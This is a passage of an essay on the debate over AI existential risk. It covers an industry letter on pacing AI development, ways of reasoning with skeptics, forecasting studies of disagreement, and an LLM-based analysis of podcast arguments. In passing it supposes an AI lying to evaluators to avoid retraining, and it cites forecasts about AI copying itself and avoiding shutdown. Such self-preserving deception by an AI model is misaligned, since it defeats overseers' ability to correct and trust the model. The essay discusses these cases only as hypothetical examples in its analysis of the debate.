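By September 2026 the signatories' practical ideas had little in common. TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026) reports that Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, were calling for a coordinated slowdown. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, wanted developers to remove all speculation about AI consciousness from their training documents. He also thought that the way Amodei's safety-minded company, Anthropic, trains its chatbot could make a superintelligence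 impossible to control. Amodei and Suleyman held these views without going back on anything they had signed.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The second text, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is a letter in which employees of the leading AI companies make a more definite request. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Their reasons are that the companies think they may be close to automating AI research, that this could speed up progress until nobody can understand or control the results, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together don't exist.

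The statement doesn't ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Amodei signed it, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from the day of publication, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total passed 1,200 within a day or so. By one rough count, though, the signatories from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made up only about 4% of those companies' AI staff.

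The letter never mentions extinction. It doesn't say how likely a disaster is, when a slowdown would be justified, who would decide, or what the tools are. Seventy signatories added comments, and these show how much disagreement the gaps allow:

- Leo Gao of OpenAI sees a "deadly race" and thinks humanity must slow down to survive.
- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the present pace is dangerous yet, but wants the option.
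- Nate Kratzer of Meta thinks the most likely outcomes are good.
- Danny Sawyer of Google fears that pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.
- Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to keep its lead.
- Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worries that many proposals for a pause would put AI into a few hands.

This is the best example so far of a proposal that would still have support if most of the arguments for it failed. If Gao is wrong about the race, Hadfield's reason for wanting the option still stands, and Sawyer's holds even if slowing down is usually a bad idea. But nearly all the reasons depend on the assumption that governments can build effective tools for pacing AI and that nobody will badly misuse them, so they would fail together if that assumption is false.

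The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thinks the vagueness was the right choice. People can sign the letter without committing to a particular view of the threat, because it calls only for preparation and doesn't spell out the full threat. He would have gone further, but doubts that a blunter text could have attracted so many important signatories. Making the names visible to everyone also helps, because a worried employee who thinks they are alone has little reason to speak up. Several signatories hoped that making the worry public would make coordination possible.

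Soares, the book's co-author, was less happy with the letter, and Mowshowitz reproduces his clause-by-clause criticism. Soares suspects that the public will take buying time to "address emerging risks" to be about AI systems breaking into other companies' computers, while many signatories mean machines that replace humanity. The letter opens by saying that a better future is "not guaranteed". Soares compares this to bridge engineers who disagree about whether their bridge has a small or a large chance of collapsing and announce that better commutes are not guaranteed. Mowshowitz replies that the ambiguity is deliberate. Soares still has a point, because an official who reads the letter as a request for better computer security may feel misled when its signatories later ask for a halt.

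### Choosing a measure

Six weeks after the letter, Amodei published a plan for slowing down. He and Altman agreed to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, but they differed on the next step. Amodei wanted exemptions from antitrust law, which might otherwise stop rival companies from coordinating, while Altman said companies could begin without waiting for an exemption or legislation, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* (2026).

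Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejected a coordinated slowdown although his own chief scientist had signed the letter. He said that each company should make its own systems safe and that legal liability already gives it a reason to, as Boston 25 News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026) reports. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, said that if the companies don't want superintelligence, they can agree not to build it, without demanding regulation in return. Huang and Isaac, in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* (2026), quote him telling the companies to stop pretending that their motives are purely altruistic.

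Zuckerberg and Sacks dispute one of the few premises the letter included, that competition makes it very hard for a company to slow down alone. Settling that dispute would take evidence about what rivals do when one company stops, not a count of signatories or proof that AI is dangerous.

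## What it means to model someone who disagrees

Zuckerberg and Sacks don't believe that companies are unable to slow down alone, so a letter that relies on that premise was never likely to move them. The skeptic on LessWrong thought that arguments always fail on skeptics in this way. The skeptic wrote under *The statement “IABIED” is true even if the book IABIED is mostly false* that no argument can convince skeptics if it is wrong about every claim of fact, and that anyone who thinks otherwise has failed to model them at all.

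Taken literally, this is wrong, because people are often convinced by false premises they believe. Ben turned back on the frozen lake because of a false belief about creaking ice. People also often reject true premises. The skeptic's own explanation, that skeptics don't believe they are wrong about the facts, is about what they reject. A better version of the reply would be that an argument can't convince somebody who rejects the premises it needs, whether or not those premises are true.

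This version holds for the main argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because its steps are mostly linked. A reader who rejects the step about training won't be persuaded by a better account of how the AI would win. But some arguments don't need the disputed premises.

An advocate can start from things the skeptic already believes. Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), says that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI but can do harm by trying. An advocate who wants them to stop could argue entirely from that second belief, while privately thinking Newport is wrong about what the companies can build. John Locke described this way of arguing in 1690 and called it *ad hominem*, a phrase that now usually means a personal attack.

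An advocate can also concede the disputed point and argue that a weaker conclusion follows "even on your view". The skeptic on LessWrong gave doom a chance of about 80% if the book's kind of superintelligence arrived, but saw no "appreciable chance" of modern methods leading to one. If that means a 5% chance, the skeptic's view still implies a 4% risk of doom by this route, and at the prices in the earlier example, testing that removed a fifth of that risk would be well worth having. If it means 0.1%, the risk is 0.08% and the same testing would cost more than it saved, so the advocate has to ask which number the skeptic has in mind.

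Sometimes one accepted route is enough. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, distinguish two ways in which AI might cause human extinction. The AI might pursue goals that conflict with human survival, or people might cause the disaster through misuse or accident, for example by using AI to design a lethal germ. They cite researchers who took an AI system built to find medicines and had it generate thousands of possible chemical weapons. A reader could reject every claim in the book about what an AI would want and still find the second route alarming. (Accepting a route doesn't mean following it all the way. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* (2026) predicts serious attacks by people using AI and wants regulation, but expects these to fall well short of ending civilization.)

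Kendiukhov expected a few arguments to survive, and these might persuade a skeptic who accepted them, but he didn't say which they were. His fallback, the long list of independent problems, is the kind of premise a skeptic rejects. The skeptic's reply is a good objection if Kendiukhov meant his "compelling case" to persuade people who reject nearly all of the book's arguments, but not if he meant only that the title claim might still be true.

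In either case, "failed to model them at all" goes too far. Kendiukhov closed by listing reasons his critics might have and asking which was theirs, which is at least an attempt to model them. But the list had no clear entry for the skeptic's position, which was that one necessary step fails and so the conclusion fails too.

### Starting from different priors

Two readers can agree on the strength of a piece of evidence and still reach very different conclusions. Suppose a safety test produces a result that is four times as likely if advanced AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so each reader should multiply their odds of catastrophe by 4. A reader with a prior of 50% starts at odds of 1 to 1 and moves to 4 to 1, which is 80%. A reader with a prior of 1% starts at 1 to 99 and moves to 4 to 99, which is about 4%.

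| Prior | After one such result | After four independent ones |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 31% | 97% |
| 1% | 4% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 20% |

Both readers multiplied their odds by four, but the first changed their mind while the second seemed barely to react, so an advocate might wrongly decide that the second hadn't listened. The second reader is responding to evidence as the advocate should want, and needs more independent evidence of the same quality.

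Readers can also disagree about the likelihood ratio. Suppose an AI system lies to its evaluators to avoid being retrained. One reader thinks that only a system with dangerous goals would be likely to lie like this. Another thinks that any system trained on human writing, including many stories about rebellious robots, would lie about as often whether or not it was dangerous. For the second reader the ratio is close to 1, so ten more examples of the same behavior wouldn't persuade them either. To persuade them, the advocate would have to argue about why the system lied.

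### The price of an unnecessary error

Hitchcock's argument about life on Mars included the false claim that Mars is an asteroid, but this didn't weaken the argument because the conclusion didn't depend on it. Advocates who find a mistake in their own case tend to hope readers will excuse it in the same way. Readers usually won't, and they shouldn't, because they can't check most of the claims in a book and have to use the ones they can check to decide how far to trust the rest.

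Suppose a reader is 70% sure that a source is reliable. She looks up one claim and finds that it's false. Reliable sources get claims of this kind wrong 5% of the time, and unreliable ones get them wrong 40% of the time. Her trust should become:

$$P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.05}{0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.035}{0.155} \approx 23\%$$

Suppose the argument needs four other claims, which she can't check, and that sources get these wrong at the same rates. Before she found the error, she should have put the chance that all four were true at 61%. Afterwards she should put it at 28%, even though the argument didn't depend on the false claim. To bring her trust in the source back to 70%, she would have to check five more claims and find them all correct.

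The same numbers protect an honest author from fault-finding. In a reliable book with fifty checkable claims, she should expect two or three to be false, whereas in an unreliable one she should expect twenty. So if she has checked all fifty and found only one mistake, the book has done well. Critics who announce a mistake seldom mention how many claims they checked. (A source with more than 95% of its arguments wrong would be far worse than the unreliable one in this example.)

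The subject of a skeptic's mistake also matters. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander says that the psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted since 2019 that the next language models would be much more intelligent than the existing ones, and has been wrong each time. This track record is a good reason to discount Pinker's next forecast of that kind, but a weaker reason to discount his views on whether a more intelligent machine would want power, because a person can be bad at one of these questions and good at the other.

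### Steelmanning and its rivals

An advocate who wants to argue from a skeptic's premises has to find out what they are. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the Ideological Turing Test to check whether someone understands an opposing view. A machine passes Alan Turing's original test if people can't tell it from a human, and a person passes Caplan's version by presenting an opponent's view as persuasively as the opponent could. *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024) explains the analogy: someone who can pass for an advocate of an idea presumably understands it as an advocate does.

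Steelmanning, by contrast, means answering the best version of an opponent's argument, even one the opponent never gave. The name reverses "straw man". Many people consider it the fairest way to argue. Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, thinks it should be used occasionally, not as a standard part of an argument.

His main reason is that what a person believes is a question of fact. If we replace someone's mistaken belief with a better one, we no longer know what they think, and it becomes harder for them to notice the mistake. We have also changed the subject, and he would like people to say so openly when they do this. People don't always like having their arguments steelmanned, either. Bensinger quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who found that improved versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my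 actual views".

Bensinger also quotes Yudkowsky, who thinks steelmanning is for when you have met only a bad version of an idea, such as a New Age guru's account of quantum mechanics, and wonder what a serious person would say. With someone you respect, he recommends trying to pass the Ideological Turing Test. He allows one cooperative use of steelmanning, which is to tell the other person that you reject their reason for a claim but accept the claim because of a different argument, and ask whether that's enough to move on. They may say no if their exact reason matters later.

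Several comments under Bensinger's post defend steelmanning. One commenter says that a philosopher who attacks a bad argument in a paper should notice if there is a good argument close to it, because readers mainly want to know whether the conclusion is true. The same commenter once spent more than an hour arguing with a religious acquaintance about whether free will can exist in a world where everything has a cause. The acquaintance believed that humans have free will even though God knows the future, so they already agreed in a sense, and the acquaintance had only objected to the commenter's wording. If either of them had tried earlier to restate the other's view in their own terms, they would have saved most of the hour.

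I think both sides are describing something real, but they are doing different jobs.

Changing a particular skeptic's mind is a different task from finding out whether AI is likely to kill everyone. Finding out requires weighing the best arguments on each side, whoever holds them, but only the skeptic's actual reasons matter for persuasion. An advocate who refutes a brilliant objection that the skeptic never held learns something about AI but doesn't change the skeptic's mind.

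The Ideological Turing Test has its own weaknesses. People are often poor judges of why they believe things, so a perfect imitation may reproduce reasons that don't explain the belief. The commenter with the religious acquaintance mentions another discussion in which they could pass the other person's test fairly well but still couldn't find a version of the view that made sense to them.

"Charity" is harder to define. Alexander takes it to mean that if a belief looks too stupid for anyone to hold, you are more likely to have misunderstood it than to have found someone who can't reason. This is useful advice for a reader about to dismiss a book. But Bensinger complains that people also use the word for being friendly and for improving the other person's argument. These can conflict with accuracy, since a correct account of someone's view may be unflattering. Charity can also become a rule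 against suspicion, though one commenter pointed out that people sometimes lie. Another recalled a debating website whose moderators took charity to mean that people are basically good and so excluded cynical arguments, which made it hard to debate corruption.

A crux is a claim that would change someone's view if they changed their mind about it, and looking for cruxes is the quickest way to find out what to argue about. The skeptic on LessWrong volunteered one, so an advocate can skip the book's ending and argue about what modern methods will produce. The search fails if there is no single crux. Carlsmith and Soares, for example, differed on so many questions that settling any one of them would have left most of their disagreement unresolved.

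### Two attempts at the other side's case

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) shows how well someone concerned about AI risk can state a skeptic's objections. Katja Grace, who works at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, sets out the usual case in three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, their goals will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe, and such systems will then take control of the future. She goes on to list the gaps she sees in this case.

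One gap in the argument is its use of the word "goal-directed". Businesses want systems that get things done, but the danger comes from systems that *maximize*, consistently choosing whatever leads to the best outcome by one fixed measure. A maximizer has a reason to control anything that might help. But a machine could tidy a house by following a huge number of if-then rules, without ever looking for a strange new way to keep it tidy. If maximizers are as hard to use safely as advocates say, customers have a reason to prefer something less ambitious. Employers are often wary of staff who pursue the company's success by unforeseen means for the same reason.

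The skeptic on LessWrong had something close to this in mind. They thought the case for doom rested on the idea that having goals means maximizing something, and hoped to write up why this fails. Grace had published a detailed version of that objection three years earlier.

Grace also disputes Yudkowsky's claim that human values are fragile, so that an AI which learned all of them except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with one perfect moment repeated forever. She compares this to a child who draws a face from memory and forgets the nose. AI systems that have learned from many photographs hardly ever make faces without noses. So if an AI learns human values from examples, it may get them slightly wrong, but it probably won't leave one out, and nobody has shown that slightly wrong values would be disastrous. She admits that this argument doesn't cover an AI that only pretends to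 have learned human values.

After each gap, Grace describes what the world might look like if that gap matters. In one such world, AI systems try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. They plan and forecast, but they don't invent technology to control everyone's brains, because nobody designed them to behave like that. In another, customers mostly want systems that turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. The second picture now looks less likely, since more capable models are also better at acting independently and at long tasks, as Alexander observes in his letter to Pinker. The Walmart picture could still turn out to be right. These descriptions help because they give both sides something to watch for.

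Swoboda and colleagues attempted the reverse, turning objections from newspapers, interviews and blogs into formal arguments. They examine the Distraction Argument, the Argument from Human Frailty and the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. They say they are less concerned with whether any particular critic holds the whole argument, so their approach is closer to steelmanning than to an Ideological Turing Test.

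Swoboda and colleagues' version of the Distraction Argument has two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while asking to regulate themselves, it allows companies to focus discussion on the future, and it leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence for the effect on investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the growth in funding and the worry about existential risk. More investment could also pay for work on present harms as well as future ones.

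The reply about investment is reasonable, but the reconstruction makes the argument slightly too easy to rebut. It puts all four effects into one premise, which is false if any one of them is missing, though a critic might think any two are distracting enough. The argument's conclusion is also about attention, not danger. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom the paper quotes, said that the risk distracts from present problems, but she also called the idea of AI destroying humanity very unlikely and said she didn't believe a superintelligence would fail to care about human values. Refuting the Distraction Argument would not address her main reason for doubting the risk.

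### Why a skeptic might be unconvinced

A skeptic may have missed an important part of the case. The sign is that they raise an objection without addressing a well-known answer to it, then change their mind when they hear that answer. Steven Pinker had mocked the idea that a machine would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination", and readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* concluded that he might not know about instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal gives a system reasons to protect itself and gather resources.

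That was a fair guess at the time, but it implied that an explanation would help. Pinker still disagrees after years of public debate, and he makes a different kind of argument in the letter that Alexander answers. He holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. An advocate who keeps sending him introductions to instrumental convergence isn't addressing that argument.

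Advocates have another reason to be careful with this diagnosis, because people may know less as a result of their skepticism rather than the other way around. A commenter under Bensinger's post suggested that people who find the first arguments for AI risk unconvincing tend to stop reading, so those who know the arguments best are mostly those who already agree.

Some skeptics differ from the advocate in their prior. They agree that the evidence favors the advocate's claim, and they become slightly more confident in it. They also give roughly the same estimate as the advocate of how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. These skeptics need more evidence or a discussion of where their prior came from.

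If a skeptic expected the evidence that alarms the advocate, that suggests the skeptic has a different causal picture. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe one in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and distinguish inventing new methods from building products and from the slow process by which people and organizations adopt them. Electric power did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories around it. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because cars that learn on real roads can't be allowed to crash millions of times.

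Narayanan and Kapoor think the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from its use, so their argument applies however fast the methods improve. A record score on a test of AI ability is therefore weak evidence against them. They apply the same reasoning to weak results. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* said that readers who were persuaded by the original essay for that reason might not have understood it. To change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds, an advocate would need evidence that an AI system can do enormous damage before many people have adopted it.

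Some skeptics want a different kind of evidence, however good the arguments are. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain that the book they review isn't full of evidence, as its title had led them to expect. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* asked for "extraordinary evidence" and found "a daisy chain of thought experiments". Its reviewer may not want a different kind of evidence, though, because "extraordinary" could simply express a low prior, which enough ordinary evidence would overcome. An advocate can ask whether an excellent thought experiment would change the reviewer's view at all. A skeptic who sincerely holds this standard will also apply it to thought experiments with good outcomes.

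A motivated skeptic changes the standard of evidence to suit the conclusion. They accept an anecdote if it's reassuring and demand a controlled trial if it isn't, or they replace each reason that fails with a new one while their confidence stays the same. Kendiukhov's sentence awkwardly resembles this. To a skeptic, a person who says their conclusion would survive losing 95% of the arguments looks like someone who never based it on them.

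Real people mix these, and some fit none of them. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) argues that the real counterargument is about framing rather than probabilities, because the industry has persuaded everyone that the people who build AI are the ones to ask about it. An advocate who replies with a better estimate from an AI researcher is still appealing to the kind of authority the article objects to.

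### Arguments and worldviews

The journalist Sigal Samuel suggests a reason why so many of these exchanges make no progress. In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* (2025), she compares going back and forth between the book and its critics to looking at the drawing that can be either a duck or a rabbit. She found each side compelling while she was reading it, but could hardly hold both in mind at once. She took this as a clue that she was comparing worldviews, which combine basic assumptions, ways of interpreting evidence and making predictions, and values. A faulty part is hard to spot from outside because all the parts fit together.

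Samuel's title is harsher than her argument. She calls many of the book's arguments "alarmingly compelling" and says that the other side has a worldview too. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, writing that their essay has "the unusual goal of stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition". So having a worldview can't be the book's flaw. Samuel advises picking each story apart, which means checking its arguments.

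Fisher and Severini (2025) think, in *Making AI Inevitable*, that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it differ less about the technology than about history, including how far ahead anyone can predict and whether progress keeps accelerating or levels off. The two groups also disagree about whether intelligence is possible without biology. Fisher and Severini describe how the writer Vernor Vinge argued in 1983 that superhuman machines were coming, though he thought no one could yet predict how, and didn't consider that important. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar distinction when they call the outcome an "easy call" and the details a "hard call."

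This may explain why Kendiukhov found his claim obvious and the skeptic found it absurd. Someone who already sees superintelligence as an opponent that will find a way to win can replace any argument that fails, because they assume an AI that can't use one weapon will find another. Someone without that picture has only the arguments they were given, so when those fail, they have no reason left to accept the claim.

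### Explaining people instead of answering them

Advocates are most tempted to model skeptics as motivated reasoners, because then they don't have to answer the skeptics' arguments. Skeptics find it just as convenient to model advocates this way. *AI is Not Normal Technology* attributes the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mainly to people wanting it to be true, though its author admits to wanting this too and then gives arguments. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* says of OpenAI's warnings that "the paranoia is the marketing." Fisher and Severini collect more examples. The investor Marc Andreessen divides the pessimists into naive ideologues and self-interested opportunists, while the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace techno-optimism to a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism. Hinton has explained his own worry partly by saying that he is "mildly depressed".

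All of these could be true without being evidence about AI. If Hinton's mood explains his high estimate, somebody else's cheerfulness may explain their low one, and neither mood affects the risk. In the 1940s C. S. Lewis invented a character called Ezekiel Bulver, who heard his mother dismiss his father's claim about the sides of a triangle by telling him that he only said so because he was a man. Lewis complained that people explain how someone came to be so silly without first showing that they are wrong. Such explanations are also very hard to disprove, since a person who had the motive would deny it too.

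In his letter to Pinker, Alexander does both but at least keeps them separate. He quotes Pinker's argument at length and answers it, pointing out for example that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, however many kinds of intelligence there are. He then announces that he will move on to impugning Pinker's honor, so a reader can take the first part seriously and skip the second.

Motives matter when the evidence is someone's word. If an executive would call the company's product dangerously powerful whether or not it was, the statement has a likelihood ratio near 1 and shouldn't change anyone's mind. GZERO Media makes this point about Anthropic and OpenAI, which were preparing to sell shares to the public. But a commercial motive explains some people's warnings better than others'. Hinton left Google so that he could criticize the industry freely, and Jacob Coxon gave his warning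 in September 2026 as he resigned from Anthropic. Neither was protecting a job by saying that AI could kill everyone, so suspicion of marketing is a poor reason to ignore them. They could still be wrong, but judging that requires examining their arguments.

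## What skeptics and concerned experts disagree about

An advocate reading a skeptic's essay can only guess why its author is unconvinced. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, tried to find out why skeptics are unconvinced by having them work with concerned experts.

The project grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran in 2022. The tournament had 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Participants had incentives to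 share their best arguments during four months of discussion, but neither side changed the other's views much, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025).

Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. The institute designed a second project partly to test this.

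### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute recruited eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants for a project whose results Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their forecasts well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. The institute found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

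The skeptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be decisive, and most of them questioned AI risk experts in three seminars. Everyone debated on an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

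The skeptics and concerned experts forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After eight weeks, the most worried skeptic still gave a lower forecast than the least worried member of the concerned group. The concerned group's forecast fell only from 25% to 20%, and even that probably overstates how much the skeptics persuaded them. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

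The two sides seem to have understood each other. In a survey at the end, participants listed the best arguments for both sides, and their summaries mostly matched what the other side wrote. A concerned participant with the alias Yael listed "Extinction looks conjunctive" for the skeptics and "Non-extinction looks conjunctive" for the concerned, and so recognized both of the lists that Carlsmith and Soares had argued over.

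This test was easier than the Ideological Turing Test because nobody had to pass for an opponent. A few participants also complained that the other group misunderstood them. But after 80 hours, it is unlikely that these skeptics remained unconvinced because they hadn't heard the arguments.

### The search for a crux

Participants and researchers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them about whether a particular event would happen by 2030. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated how likely the event was and how high the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened.

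Rosenberg and colleagues give a hypothetical example of an excellent crux. Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but they agree that it would be 90% if AI caused an enormous economic boom by 2030 and below 1% if it didn't. Alice gives the boom a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Their disagreement is almost entirely about whether the boom will come, so by 2030 they will agree about the risk.

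Nobody found a crux like that. The best question for bringing the two groups together was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that a leading AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. For a typical pair with one member from each group, the researchers expect the answer to narrow the gap between their risk estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. If METR does reach that conclusion, the median skeptic's risk estimate will rise from 0.1% to 1%.

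The expected effect is small partly for a mathematical reason. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of moving above 1%, because a 10% chance of ending up at 1% would already account for the full 0.1%. So very confident skeptics have to expect to stay skeptical, whatever question they are asked. They may still be wrong about this if something they thought nearly impossible happens.

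The groups also wanted to know different things. If most people who had thought carefully about it agreed on a theoretical solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 2%, while the median skeptic's wouldn't change. If AI killed people in two separate disasters, the second deadlier than the first, the skeptics' median would rise to 1.3%.

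For each group, the most informative question about the period to 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. For concerned participants, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares, would say they had halved their estimates. That would not change the median skeptic's estimate at all. For skeptics, the question was whether other superforecasters would change their minds. Each group was therefore partly waiting for its own members, but this needn't be conformity, since people you trust have probably learned something if they change their minds.

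Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median member of either group would estimate the same risk whether or not the US economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, the government required testing before developers deploy AI, or AI systems wrote popular apps and review articles for good journals without help.

### Agreement about the next thousand years

The two groups agreed closely about how capable AI would become but disagreed about what would follow. The median skeptic gave a 90% probability that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. However, the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

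The researchers then asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including AI killing half of humanity or making life miserable for the people who remained. The skeptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

It's hard to tell how much of this agreement comes from the longer period, because the question also covered more outcomes. The wider range can't be the whole explanation, because the medians were still 1% and 32% when the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. So the time allowed seems to matter a great deal, although nobody has a record of successful thousand-year forecasts, and many participants were modest about theirs.

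The answers also make the label "skeptic" a little misleading. One skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

These were only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so the medians don't represent superforecasters or AI researchers in general. Participants had about ten minutes for most of the crux questions. They also judged each event separately, so the study can't show how they would react to several surprises at once.

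### Hundreds of interviews

Participants in the adversarial collaboration spent weeks talking to each other. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) instead looked for the sources of disagreement in existing conversations, using 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Fridman, a computer scientist, interviews researchers, executives and writers, often for two or three hours.

Three language models did most of the analysis. Two independently summarized what each guest said about AI's effects and risks, and the third checked the summaries against the transcript and combined them. The first two then listed each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated premises that the argument needed. They labeled each premise as a fact, forecast, cause, definition or value and recorded how the premises fitted together. The third model again made the final choice.

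The models compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different guest. When two conclusions contradicted each other, the models looked for the conflicting premises. They separated root disagreements from those that would disappear once another disagreement was settled. For example, two guests might disagree about whether a law is urgent only because they disagree about how fast AI is improving.

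| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the rest. Guests talked about facts more than anything else, but facts caused only half as many disagreements as one would expect from their share of the discussion. Forecasts caused more than twice as many as expected.

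The method can reveal other patterns. On friendship with AI, values and definitions seemed to matter more, although there were too few arguments to be confident. Eugenia Kuyda, who builds AI companions, said they can reduce loneliness. Andrew Huberman, a neuroscientist, didn't dispute that but thought contact with real people was better.

### One chain or several

Koçak and colleagues also counted the separate chains of reasoning that led to each conclusion. Across all topics, only 118 of the 1,943 conclusions (6.1%) had more than one. Guests therefore seldom gave a second argument for a conclusion, though the case for AI risk as a whole may have several. Pessimistic conclusions used slightly more premises on average than optimistic ones (5.85 against 5.47). The extra premises could make pessimistic conclusions more fragile, or pessimists may have felt they had more to explain.

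The paper's main example compares Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks the dangers are overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has put the chance of catastrophe at 99%. LeCun has three parallel arguments for his conclusion. One is that personal AI assistants will block manipulative AIs, as spam filters block junk mail, and that new discoveries will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He says countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs.

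Yampolskiy makes a single argument whose steps depend on one another. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says such control would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more, even though the system could rewrite itself. He argues that no proof could guarantee this and that there is no second chance after an existential catastrophe.

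LeCun's case looks sturdier than Yampolskiy's because it can apparently survive the loss of one argument, but his arguments may share an error. The comparison of their views traces four of their other disagreements to whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. If LeCun is wrong about that, several of his replies could fail together. Yampolskiy's chain of reasoning is less fragile than it looks, because the problem of bugs remains even if a critic rejects the analogy with perpetual motion.

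Yampolskiy's and LeCun's conclusions may not conflict. Yampolskiy says nobody can guarantee safety forever, and LeCun says the risks are manageable. A person can hold both views, as most people do about air travel.

Much depends on the models' judgment, since they had to supply at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains and accepted 196 without reservation, which is reassuring about the extraction. But they worked from machine-written summaries, and deciding whether two chains conflict is a harder task. The labels can be debatable too. The models labeled as "factual" a disagreement about whether the history of countermeasures applies to disasters nobody can recover from, but LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree on every event in that history and still disagree about whether it applies.

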